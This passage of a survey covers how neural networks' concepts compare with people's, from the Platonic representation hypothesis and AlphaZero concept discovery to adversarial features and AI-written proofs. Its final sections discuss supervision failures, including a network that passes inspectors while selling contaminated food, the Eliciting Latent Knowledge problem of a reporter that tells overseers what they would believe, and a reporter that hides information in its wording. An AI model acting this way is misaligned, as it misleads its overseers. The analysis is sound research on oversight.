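Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that comparing distances is a stricter test than comparing neighbours. Two networks with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but networks with identical neighbours can have very different distances. Shi and colleagues also think that Gröger and colleagues' correction may remove too much. The score that the best-matching layers would reach by chance rises with the number of dimensions a network effectively uses, and for one family of language models the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. These results leave open whether networks are converging on the same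 overall distances.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to measure agreement across a whole collection without comparing distances. They linked all the items in each network by the shortest possible tree, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This count rose with the networks' ability, but the rise flattened when the shared links also had to be similar in length. The tree may add less than it appears to, since Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

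### Similar arrangements, different concepts

Even a perfect match in distances wouldn't show that two networks have the same concepts. One network might have a feature b for beaks and a feature f for feathers, while a second has the features (b + f)/√2 and (b − f)/√2 instead. This rotates the space without changing any distance, so every measure in this section would give the pair a perfect score. But someone who examined the second network's features one by one would find none for beaks.

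In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of networks and measured how well they could translate one network's activations into the other's and whether individual features matched. Training for good translation did not reliably produce matching features, nor did training for matching features reliably produce good translation. They then showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature in one network and asked them to choose the corresponding set of images from the other. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with a high alignment score as for features with a low one. The score therefore reflects something people can see, though the difference is modest.

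*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical problem that similar internal structure does not settle what the structure represents. Two networks may match because both picked up the same accidental correlation. For example, if one network tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, a second network trained on the same photographs would probably learn to use the snow too. The two would agree closely, but both would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. A supervisor who used one to check the other would be falsely reassured, so agreement with people has to be tested separately.

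### Comparing networks with people

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for such agreement in Pythia, a family of language models. For each concept, such as "cat", they used 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, and kept the neurons whose activity separated the two groups well. They measured the similarity of two concepts with the ratio Bau and colleagues used for image regions, dividing the number of neurons the concepts share by the number that belong to either. If "cat" and "dog" have 100 neurons each and share 50, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers compared these similarities with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.77 for one with a billion parameters and 0.79 for one with 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84.

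The models also seem to share some of the hierarchy in human categories. In the largest model, 42 per cent of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also belonged to "animal", compared with about 8 per cent or less in two controls. But sentences about cats often mention dogs, so some of the shared neurons may respond to pets as a topic. People's ratings may partly reflect the same association.

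The other way to compare networks with people is to ask both the same questions. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 language models which of two objects was more similar to a third. They collected 35,000 answers from each model about 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and used them to place the objects in a space where similar ones are close together. They compared each model's space with one based on 4.7 million judgments by more than 12,000 people. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, matched people significantly better than models without it. The number of parameters made little difference. The study used only the models' answers, so some of the advantage of instruction tuning may come from understanding the question better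 rather than from having more human-like concepts.

In both studies, model size had little effect on how closely models matched people, at least above a billion parameters. In the tests of the Platonic hypothesis, better language models matched vision models more closely, at least for broad groups. These studies used different models and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to expect networks' concepts to become more human simply because they become more alike. The many unexplained components in AlphaZero's later layers are another reason for caution.

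### Human similarity depends on context

People's judgments also change with context, which makes them an awkward standard. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog could be the odd one out, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. But when people saw the three beside a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe, because the dog and the cart both involve animals.

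A simplified version of their method shows how a network can imitate this. Describe each picture by two numbers, one for animals and one for vehicles, which makes the dog (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1). Let the context set a weight for each number, a for animals and v for vehicles, and define the similarity of pictures x and y as

a·x₁y₁ + v·x₂y₂.

The cart's similarity to the dog is then a, its similarity to the canoe is v, and the dog and canoe have a similarity of 0. If a = 1 and v = 2, the cart is paired with the canoe and the dog is left over. With a deer as the context picture, the weights might become a = 3 and v = 1, which would leave the canoe over instead. In the real method, a small network learns the weights from the context picture and applies them to a vision model's much longer lists of numbers. This method predicted people's choices up to 15 per cent better than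 a version that ignored the context.

Some of the vision models in this experiment came from Muttenthaler and colleagues, who had retrained them on human similarity judgments (*Nature*, 2025). The retraining gives each model one improved arrangement of pictures, which it uses for every purpose. Born and colleagues found that adding context helped both the retrained models and the original ones. A network can therefore move closer to people's average judgments and still group things differently from a person with a particular purpose in mind.

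### Typical cases and unusual ones

A supervisor can usually judge a clear case, such as a duck on a pond, without help. The difficult cases are those where a concept only partly applies, and high average agreement between a model and people is weak evidence that the model handles them as people do. If a model ranked 1,000 pairs of words exactly as people do, except for ten pairs that it put at the wrong end of the list, the rank correlation would still be about 0.94. That is higher than the agreement Fedzechkina and colleagues report between people.

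Some evidence suggests that learned concepts match human ones less closely away from the obvious cases. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues report that language models sort words into much the same broad categories as people do, but only weakly reflect people's judgements of how typical each member is. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and the models' representations often miss such differences. Shani and colleagues' interpretation is that the models compress categories more efficiently, while people keep detail that a purely statistical summary would drop. The million-item test of vision and language models is consistent with this, since the networks still agreed on broad groups but hardly at all on an item's closest neighbours. However, that test compared networks with each other, not with people, and an item can have unusual neighbours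 without being an unusual example of its category.

None of these studies measured agreement separately on the cases that people themselves find hard to classify. Uber's software had trouble classifying the woman pushing her bicycle across the road in Tempe. A learned "pedestrian" direction could agree with people on almost every photograph in a test collection and still be nearly inactive for her. That failure would hardly change the average score, because the collection has so few people like her.

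## Do some networks have concepts that people lack?

A network's concepts may fail to cover a case that people would recognise. A network can also rely on a distinction that nobody has drawn. Barez and colleagues consider these machine-only concepts underexplored, because most interpretability research deals with concepts that people readily understand.

People can lack a concept and still be able to learn it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts people understand from concepts they could understand, and proposes that people could understand any network's concepts if given the right explanation. This is hard to refute, because people may fail to learn a concept only because it was explained badly. Researchers can more easily test whether people already have a particular concept, by teaching it to the best available experts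 and seeing whether they improve.

### Searching AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack. The system had learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game.

AlphaZero's tree search explores many lines of play from a position, chooses one and rejects the rest. The researchers assumed that something AlphaZero values is more strongly present throughout the chosen line than in a rejected one. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations after move t of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same point in the rejected line. They looked for a concept direction v by solving

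minimise ‖v‖₁ such that vᵀzₜ⁺ ≥ vᵀzₜ⁻ for every move t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, so that v involves few neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons and each line has two moves:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

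Setting every entry of v to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so this example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher after each move. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). Only the first neuron is consistently more active in the chosen line, and the other two get a weight of zero.

The researchers added conditions from rejected lines that branched off later and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. To find knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training, they used positions in which two strong versions of it preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other.

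The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing the rank of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, at the end of the network's main body, the activations had a rank of 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. In the layer that produces the moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't seem to explain the gap.

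Schut and colleagues took the extra directions as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. But those directions may not represent additional concepts. AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network may just encode positions from such games in more detail.

### Two filters

The search produced many vectors, some of which fitted only a single position or described something players already knew. The researchers therefore tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished version's choices in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

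Students improved much more with the concept's positions than with random ones. After 50 passes through a small set, they played the test positions as well as versions of AlphaZero that had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. They also did better on random positions, so they learned some general chess as well as the concept. Requiring a student that didn't already know the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

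A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers rebuilt each v from the k main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the k main directions in human games. The novelty score is

error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games,

where the error is the squared length of whatever part of v remains unexplained. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0), the error is 0.8² = 0.64. If AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the error is 0.6² = 0.36, and the novelty score is 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so of every 1,000 candidates about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

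The novelty filter compares games, though, and games are an imperfect record of what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom use it because it is too risky with little time left. Schut and colleagues mention that people play to exploit an opponent's limited time and energy, while AlphaZero tries to play optimally. Neither filter tested whether changing AlphaZero's activations along v would make it choose a different plan.

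### Four grandmasters

The researchers tested the surviving concepts with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in the same puzzles, and finally solved a new set. The researchers did not tell them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain |
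|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |

The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's last score as 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain printed beside it fits a total of 16 puzzles. With either total, the grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before.

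Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which the paper calls statistically significant. But its reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. With 8 concepts up, 2 down and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain is then at most about 2.8 standard errors, which is still suggestive. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives a probability of 0.11 for a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 by chance.

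The bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. The researchers trained the student network on random positions as a comparison, but no grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The four who took part may have learned only that the answer was usually counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster's rise from 0 to 5 could reflect learning AlphaZero's concepts, learning to expect counterintuitive moves, or an easier second set of puzzles.

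The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A player who noticed that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves would score better without having grasped any particular concept, and one who found an equally good alternative would get no credit. The study could have addressed the second problem by using an independent engine to measure how much of the advantage each answer preserved.

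*AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes the researcher Marc Lanctot on a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs introduced creative moves. This is broader evidence that people learn from such programs, but players can copy a good move without having the concept behind it.

### New concepts or new priorities?

In one of the study's positions, White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps an advantage.

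In another position, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to that same square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

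Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses, regrouping and sacrificing material. AlphaZero may simply weigh these things differently, and players with the same concepts can make opposite decisions if their weights differ. Suppose that two players judge positions by adding up material and the exposure of the enemy king, and that a sacrifice loses 3 points of material and adds 2 points of exposure. A player who weights the two equally gets −3 + 2 = −1 and rejects the sacrifice, while a player who counts exposure three times as much gets −3 + 6 = 3 and accepts it.

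Schut and colleagues partly accept this. They count both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. They report that AlphaZero emphasizes material less than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also argue that a combination of known ideas can be new if it is specific to a particular arrangement of pieces. Ordinary chess terms support this argument. For example, anyone who knows how the pieces move could work out a fork, but players who have the concept find forks faster.

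AlphaZero's concept should be judged by whether its positions really belong together, not by whether known ideas can describe it. The best evidence that they do is that training a student network on some of the positions helped it with the rest. The evidence from people is weaker. On the concept that includes the queen sacrifice, one grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. The researchers admit that they can't identify exactly what its puzzles have in common, though they found links to the known concepts of space and recapture. A more direct test would be to rebuild v from the directions of all the human concepts they could find and measure how much of v remained.

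AlphaZero certainly contained information about these positions that world champions did not have, and the champions probably learned some of it. It is much less clear that this information consists of separate concepts that people lacked.

### Do the deeper layers become alien?

In another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks in general develop increasingly "alien" representations as they get closer to choosing a move. They examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where enemy pawns can't drive a knight away). The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 they were typically only 50 to 65 per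 cent accurate, not far above guessing.

The drop shows that these probes detect human concepts less accurately, but not that other concepts replace them. The network may just discard information it no longer needs. To evaluate a knight's move to an outpost, it first has to determine that the square is safe from pawns. Once it has used this to rate the move highly, the last layers can pass on the rating without the information about pawns.

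The design of the study makes this explanation more likely. The network reads a position as a sequence of symbols, followed by a move. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations at the point in the sequence where the network estimates the move's probability. Information about the position could be reduced to a verdict there but survive elsewhere in the sequence. The third kind read the whole sequence and also found a decline, which would count against this explanation if the probe had worked well. But it was only 57 to 67 per cent accurate on ordinary chess, against 71 to 82 per cent for a simpler linear probe that it could in principle have copied. Its low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of training it more than they reflect the network.

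The early scores may also be too high because the input includes the network's chosen move. For example, a queenside pawn push strongly hints that the position illustrates "advancement of the queenside pawns". Four of the six concepts suggest a pawn or knight move, and the best probe scored 83 to 86 per cent on them, compared with 77 and 78 per cent on the other two, centre control and open lines.

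AlphaZero shows no comparable collapse. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* probed whole layers and found that most human concepts stayed readable in the second half of the network. Schut and colleagues' ranks also fit the simpler explanation. Between layer 19 and the layer that produces the moves, the rank fell by 18 per cent for AlphaZero's games and 17 per cent for human ones, so some information seems to disappear before the network produces a move, whoever played the game.

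Stronger play in deeper layers is not necessarily less human. Maia-3 learned to imitate people, and Litman found that it draws on deeper attention layers when set to a higher skill level. Litman compares this to the way human players plan further ahead as they improve.

Lomasov and colleagues' other main result is more convincing. They tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. Accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 per cent, and the network's play drops from grandmaster strength towards amateur level there. This is good evidence that the network's concepts are less general than a strong player's, but a narrower version of a human concept is not a concept that people lack.

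### Motifs in chess and Go

Researchers can also leave the network's activations alone and look for new concepts that explain its moves. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to write short programs, or motifs, that each answer yes or no about a position. They scored a motif f on 200,000 positions rated by Stockfish:

Δ(f) = share of winning positions where f is true − share of losing positions where f is true.

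"The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, so Δ, the difference between the two, is 56 percentage points. The method, BinProp, kept any motif with a Δ above 1 point unless it largely overlapped with a better one. Eight language models found 192 motifs in 100 rounds each.

Press and Golubev then used the motifs to explain why Stockfish preferred one move to another. A good explanation should be

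- true in positions that follow the better move,
- false in positions that follow the worse move,
- false in near misses, where the player makes the better move but later throws the advantage away.

The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. The near misses help rule out accidental differences, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent when the researchers simply asked it for an explanation, and 29.6 per cent with BinProp. On Go, its score rose from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent.

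Most of the common motifs, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops, are familiar to any club player, but others are odd. One from Claude Opus 5 compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the piece that moves, and applies when the opponent's share is at least 12 percentage points higher. One from the Chinese model GLM-5.2 counts only the pieces in a block of squares around the centre. Chess has no standard terms for these, but anyone can follow them once they are written down.

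The motifs may not correspond to anything inside Stockfish, however. Press and Golubev measured how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, and they say this doesn't test whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. Choosing the best available motif for each position with hindsight would have raised the average score to 66 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from picking the wrong motif, and the low scores aren't evidence of hidden concepts. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanation in 60 per cent of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the players may have had no preference.

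### Patterns that people overlook

Image classifiers provide a different kind of candidate. An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered very slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that these alterations often contain real information about the classes. They called a feature f useful if it goes with the correct label on average:

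E[y·f(x)] > 0,

where x is a picture and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A useful feature is *non-robust* if small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture can destroy or reverse this relation.

In one experiment, researchers gave photographs from ten classes random new labels and altered each photograph slightly until an existing network assigned it the new label. To a person, most of the labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats or ships. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Only the slight alterations linked the training pictures to their labels, so those alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and ships.

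In a harder version, all photographs of a given class got the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 44 per cent right.

Later work narrowed the claim. Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some adversarial examples fool a network but are useless for training a new one, so they are ordinary errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features predict labels but are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. This makes them poor examples of a reusable unit of knowledge.

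People may also perceive non-robust features to some degree. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that when people had to say which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, they chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were tiny. The effect was small, and people don't normally classify animals this way. Non-robust features are still the clearest case of networks relying on patterns that people don't use, though they may not count as concepts.

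### New constructions in AI proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written proofs of many open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, let a, b and c each be 0, 1 or 2, where adding 1 to 2 gives 0, and take the rules b = a + 1, c = b + 1 and a = c + 2. Together, the rules require a = a + 4, which is the same as a = a + 1. This is impossible, so at most two of the rules can hold at once.

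In some large puzzles, an assignment of values can satisfy nearly all the rules, while in others no assignment can satisfy more than a tiny fraction. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, roughly meaning that no fast method exists unless a huge range of other hard problems also have one. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread.

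Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, sent her first impressions of the proof to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing out a solution with enough redundancy that a few random checks can expose a false one. She added that the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, which are both well known, but "some alien craziness".

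Some of this impression came from the writing. Moshkovitz found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help, and a language model had to gather the key properties of the construction from statements scattered through the text. She still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, also lists the construction as new, but shows how much related work people had already done. In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests to get past the same obstacle, but couldn't combine them with the rest of the argument. The AI proof keeps the simpler test and changes the noise, the random disturbance that the test applies. The new noise rarely spoils a correct solution, but limits false ones enough for an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra to apply unchanged.

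This is probably a better example of an idea that people lacked than anything in the chess studies. But it is written down in a proof that defines the code. A computer has checked the argument, and any specialist can study it. By Freiesleben's standard, the concept becomes human as soon as one specialist has learned it. AlphaZero's concept directions, by contrast, came with no definition, so the researchers had to guess their meaning from examples.

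The proof is also weak evidence about the model's activations. While writing it, the model may have represented the new code as a single concept, or it may have assembled the code from familiar pieces and kept whatever worked. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities only by probing and intervening on the model. Conversely, a model could rely on a concept that never appears in anything it writes.

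Writing an idea down doesn't always make it accessible. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Reading it at one line per second would take 201 days without a break. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) reports that many AI proofs are too big for people to digest. A proof of that size might contain several new concepts that nobody has found, or none.

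Shorter proofs are easier to make understandable. ChatGPT supplied the proof of one theorem in *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026). The human authors found the proof "not readily understandable", so they restructured and rewrote it until other mathematicians could follow it.

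## What does a mismatch of concepts do to supervision?

Mathematicians can have a computer check an AI proof that they can't follow, but the supervisor of a working system usually has nothing like a proof checker. Supervisors state a goal, grade the results, ask the system what it knows and, if they have access, watch its activations. All four methods depend on the system sorting cases roughly as the supervisor does. A mismatch can stay hidden for a long time, because two different ways of sorting may give the same result in every case so far.

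### Safe food and cold food

Suppose a supermarket uses a neural network to manage its chilled food, and the manager wants the network to sell only food that is safe to eat. In the training records with safety labels, every unsafe product had been warm for too long. The network could learn to sort products by whether they had stayed cold, and it would get every label right. Then a cheese arrives that was contaminated with *Listeria* at the dairy. These bacteria can grow in a fridge, so the cheese is dangerous even though it has stayed cold and looks and smells normal.

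The network will still put the cheese on the shelf if told to "sell only safe food", because training has tied "safe" to "kept cold". Inspectors who look only at the cheese and its temperature log will approve the decision, and their grades will reinforce it. If the manager asks whether the cheese is safe, the network will answer yes. That answer is correct for the category the network learned, so it isn't a lie in any ordinary sense.

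Monitoring the activations may also fail, even if they contain the information. Suppose the network also learns to forecast refunds, from records that include some contaminated batches nobody had labelled for safety. One neuron, h₁, measures how long a product has been warm, and another, h₂, responds to signs of contamination. The manager trains a probe for "unsafe" on the labelled records, where h₂ is always 0, so the probe's weight on h₂ stays at its starting value of 0. If the probe's final weights are (1, 0), a product left out overnight, with activations (3, 0), scores 3. The contaminated cheese, with activations (0, 3), scores 0, the same as good cheese.

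If the network had nothing like h₂, no method of reading its activations could reveal the danger, and the manager would need another source of information, such as laboratory tests. Much of the theory concerns the case where the network contains the information, but in a form that doesn't match the supervisor's words.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

A system's categories can also change after somebody has given it a goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the result an *ontological crisis*. An agent's "ontology" is the model it uses to predict the results of its actions. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal would no longer separate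 good states from bad ones.

The agent's goal is a function U that assigns a value to every state of the old model. To use U in the new model, the agent needs a translation φ from new states to old ones, so that a new state s has the value U(φ(s)). De Blanc searches for a φ, and a translation back, that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. Starting from a state in either model, translating it into the other, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the first model alone. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

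In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search was:

| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
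| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

New position 5 therefore gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to carry over because the agent can see the end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand at old position 3, the same translation would give new position 4 a value of 1 and new position 3 a value of about 0.5, and the original goal doesn't determine whether those values are right.

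De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also carries over whatever goal the agent began with. If the supermarket network's goal is "kept cold", a faithful translation will preserve that goal even after the network learns about bacteria.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep the same format when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because designers care about an agent's effects on the world, and an agent that pursues a signal may learn to manipulate the signal.

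### Two reporters with the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor takes images from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions that lead to a video they would rate highly. Keeping the diamond in place produces a good video, but so does putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the second video correctly, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so its activations probably contain information about the picture.

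The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations z and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the correct answers for situations simple enough that they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would fit these answers:

- A *direct translator* reads from z where the diamond is and puts that into human terms. Its answer is t(z).
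- A *human simulator* reads from z only what the camera will show, v(z), and works out what a person who saw this video and the list of actions, a, would believe. Its answer is H(v(z), a).

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture that nobody could notice | No | Yes |

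Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, because people couldn't label the third correctly. In those rows t(z) = H(v(z), a), so both reporters have zero error, and training that only reduces error favours neither. If people consistently misjudge 1 per cent of the examples, training even favours the simulator, because it can match every label while the translator matches only 99 per cent.

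This failure can occur even when the predictor's concepts match human ones. People understand what it means for a picture to block a camera, and the predictor might represent it much as they do, but the reporter still goes wrong because its training rewards it for saying whatever people would believe. A mismatch adds to the problem because the less the predictor's model resembles a human one, the more complicated the translation becomes. Christiano and colleagues call finding the right correspondence *ontology identification*, and were unsure whether it made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent.

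### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues examined remedies through a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for any conceivable case where it fails.

Researchers have proposed several ways to get better labels. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results truthfully. That would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning any person could do about the video. Such a reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training a network to predict something may take much less work than finding an explanation for it. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. If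 so, they couldn't use it to label anything except the images.

Other proposals keep the labels and penalise a property that distinguishes the simulator. The first three in the table come from Christiano and colleagues. The other two come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest that received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
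|---|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, the translator only some definitions | If the predictor works with atoms, defining "a person in the room" may be harder than modelling human reasoning |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator reuses work the predictor has already done | In a huge predictor, even looking up the answer may take longer than imitating a person |
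| Penalise use of the predictor's last results | The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last | If a thief will act only when undetectable, it may be clear that people will see nothing wrong before it is clear whether a theft occurs |
| Penalise sudden changes of answer between similar situations | As a thief puts up a screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it | The predictor may store facts like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
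| Reward answers that help a second AI | True answers carry useful information about the vault | The reporter can hide information for the second AI in its wording, or in answers that people can't check |

All these counterexamples are imaginary, and some require an unusual kind of predictor. They show that a method might fail, but not that it would fail on a real network. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on systems with human-level ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning. Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

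### Must shared concepts come before shared values?

Most work on making AI systems act acceptably concerns values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and machines first need to share the same concepts. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into both. A child without the concept of volume may find it hard to agree with an adult on how to share the juice, even if both want to be fair.

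The adult and the child could still agree. If the adult lets the child choose, the child takes the tall glass and both are satisfied. But the agreement is fragile, because the child would also take the tall glass if it held slightly less. Shared concepts may not be necessary for an acceptable outcome, but without them it is hard to know which new cases the agreement covers.

Rane and colleagues also cite the Tempe crash, which they attribute to the Uber car having no concept of a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. That was one of several causes. The car was also programmed to delay emergency braking, and better concepts alone would not have removed that delay.

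Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) make a stronger, mathematical case in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, which studies machines that infer what people want from what they do. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. On some days she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A machine that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food. The machine goes wrong by assuming that Alice has a category she lacks.

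Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two it is behind the building and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that people go to the place they prefer 90 per cent of the time when they think they can reach both, and that the two preferences start out equally likely. If the machine takes it for granted that she knows about the building, the likelihood of her trips is

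- 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery,
- 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant.

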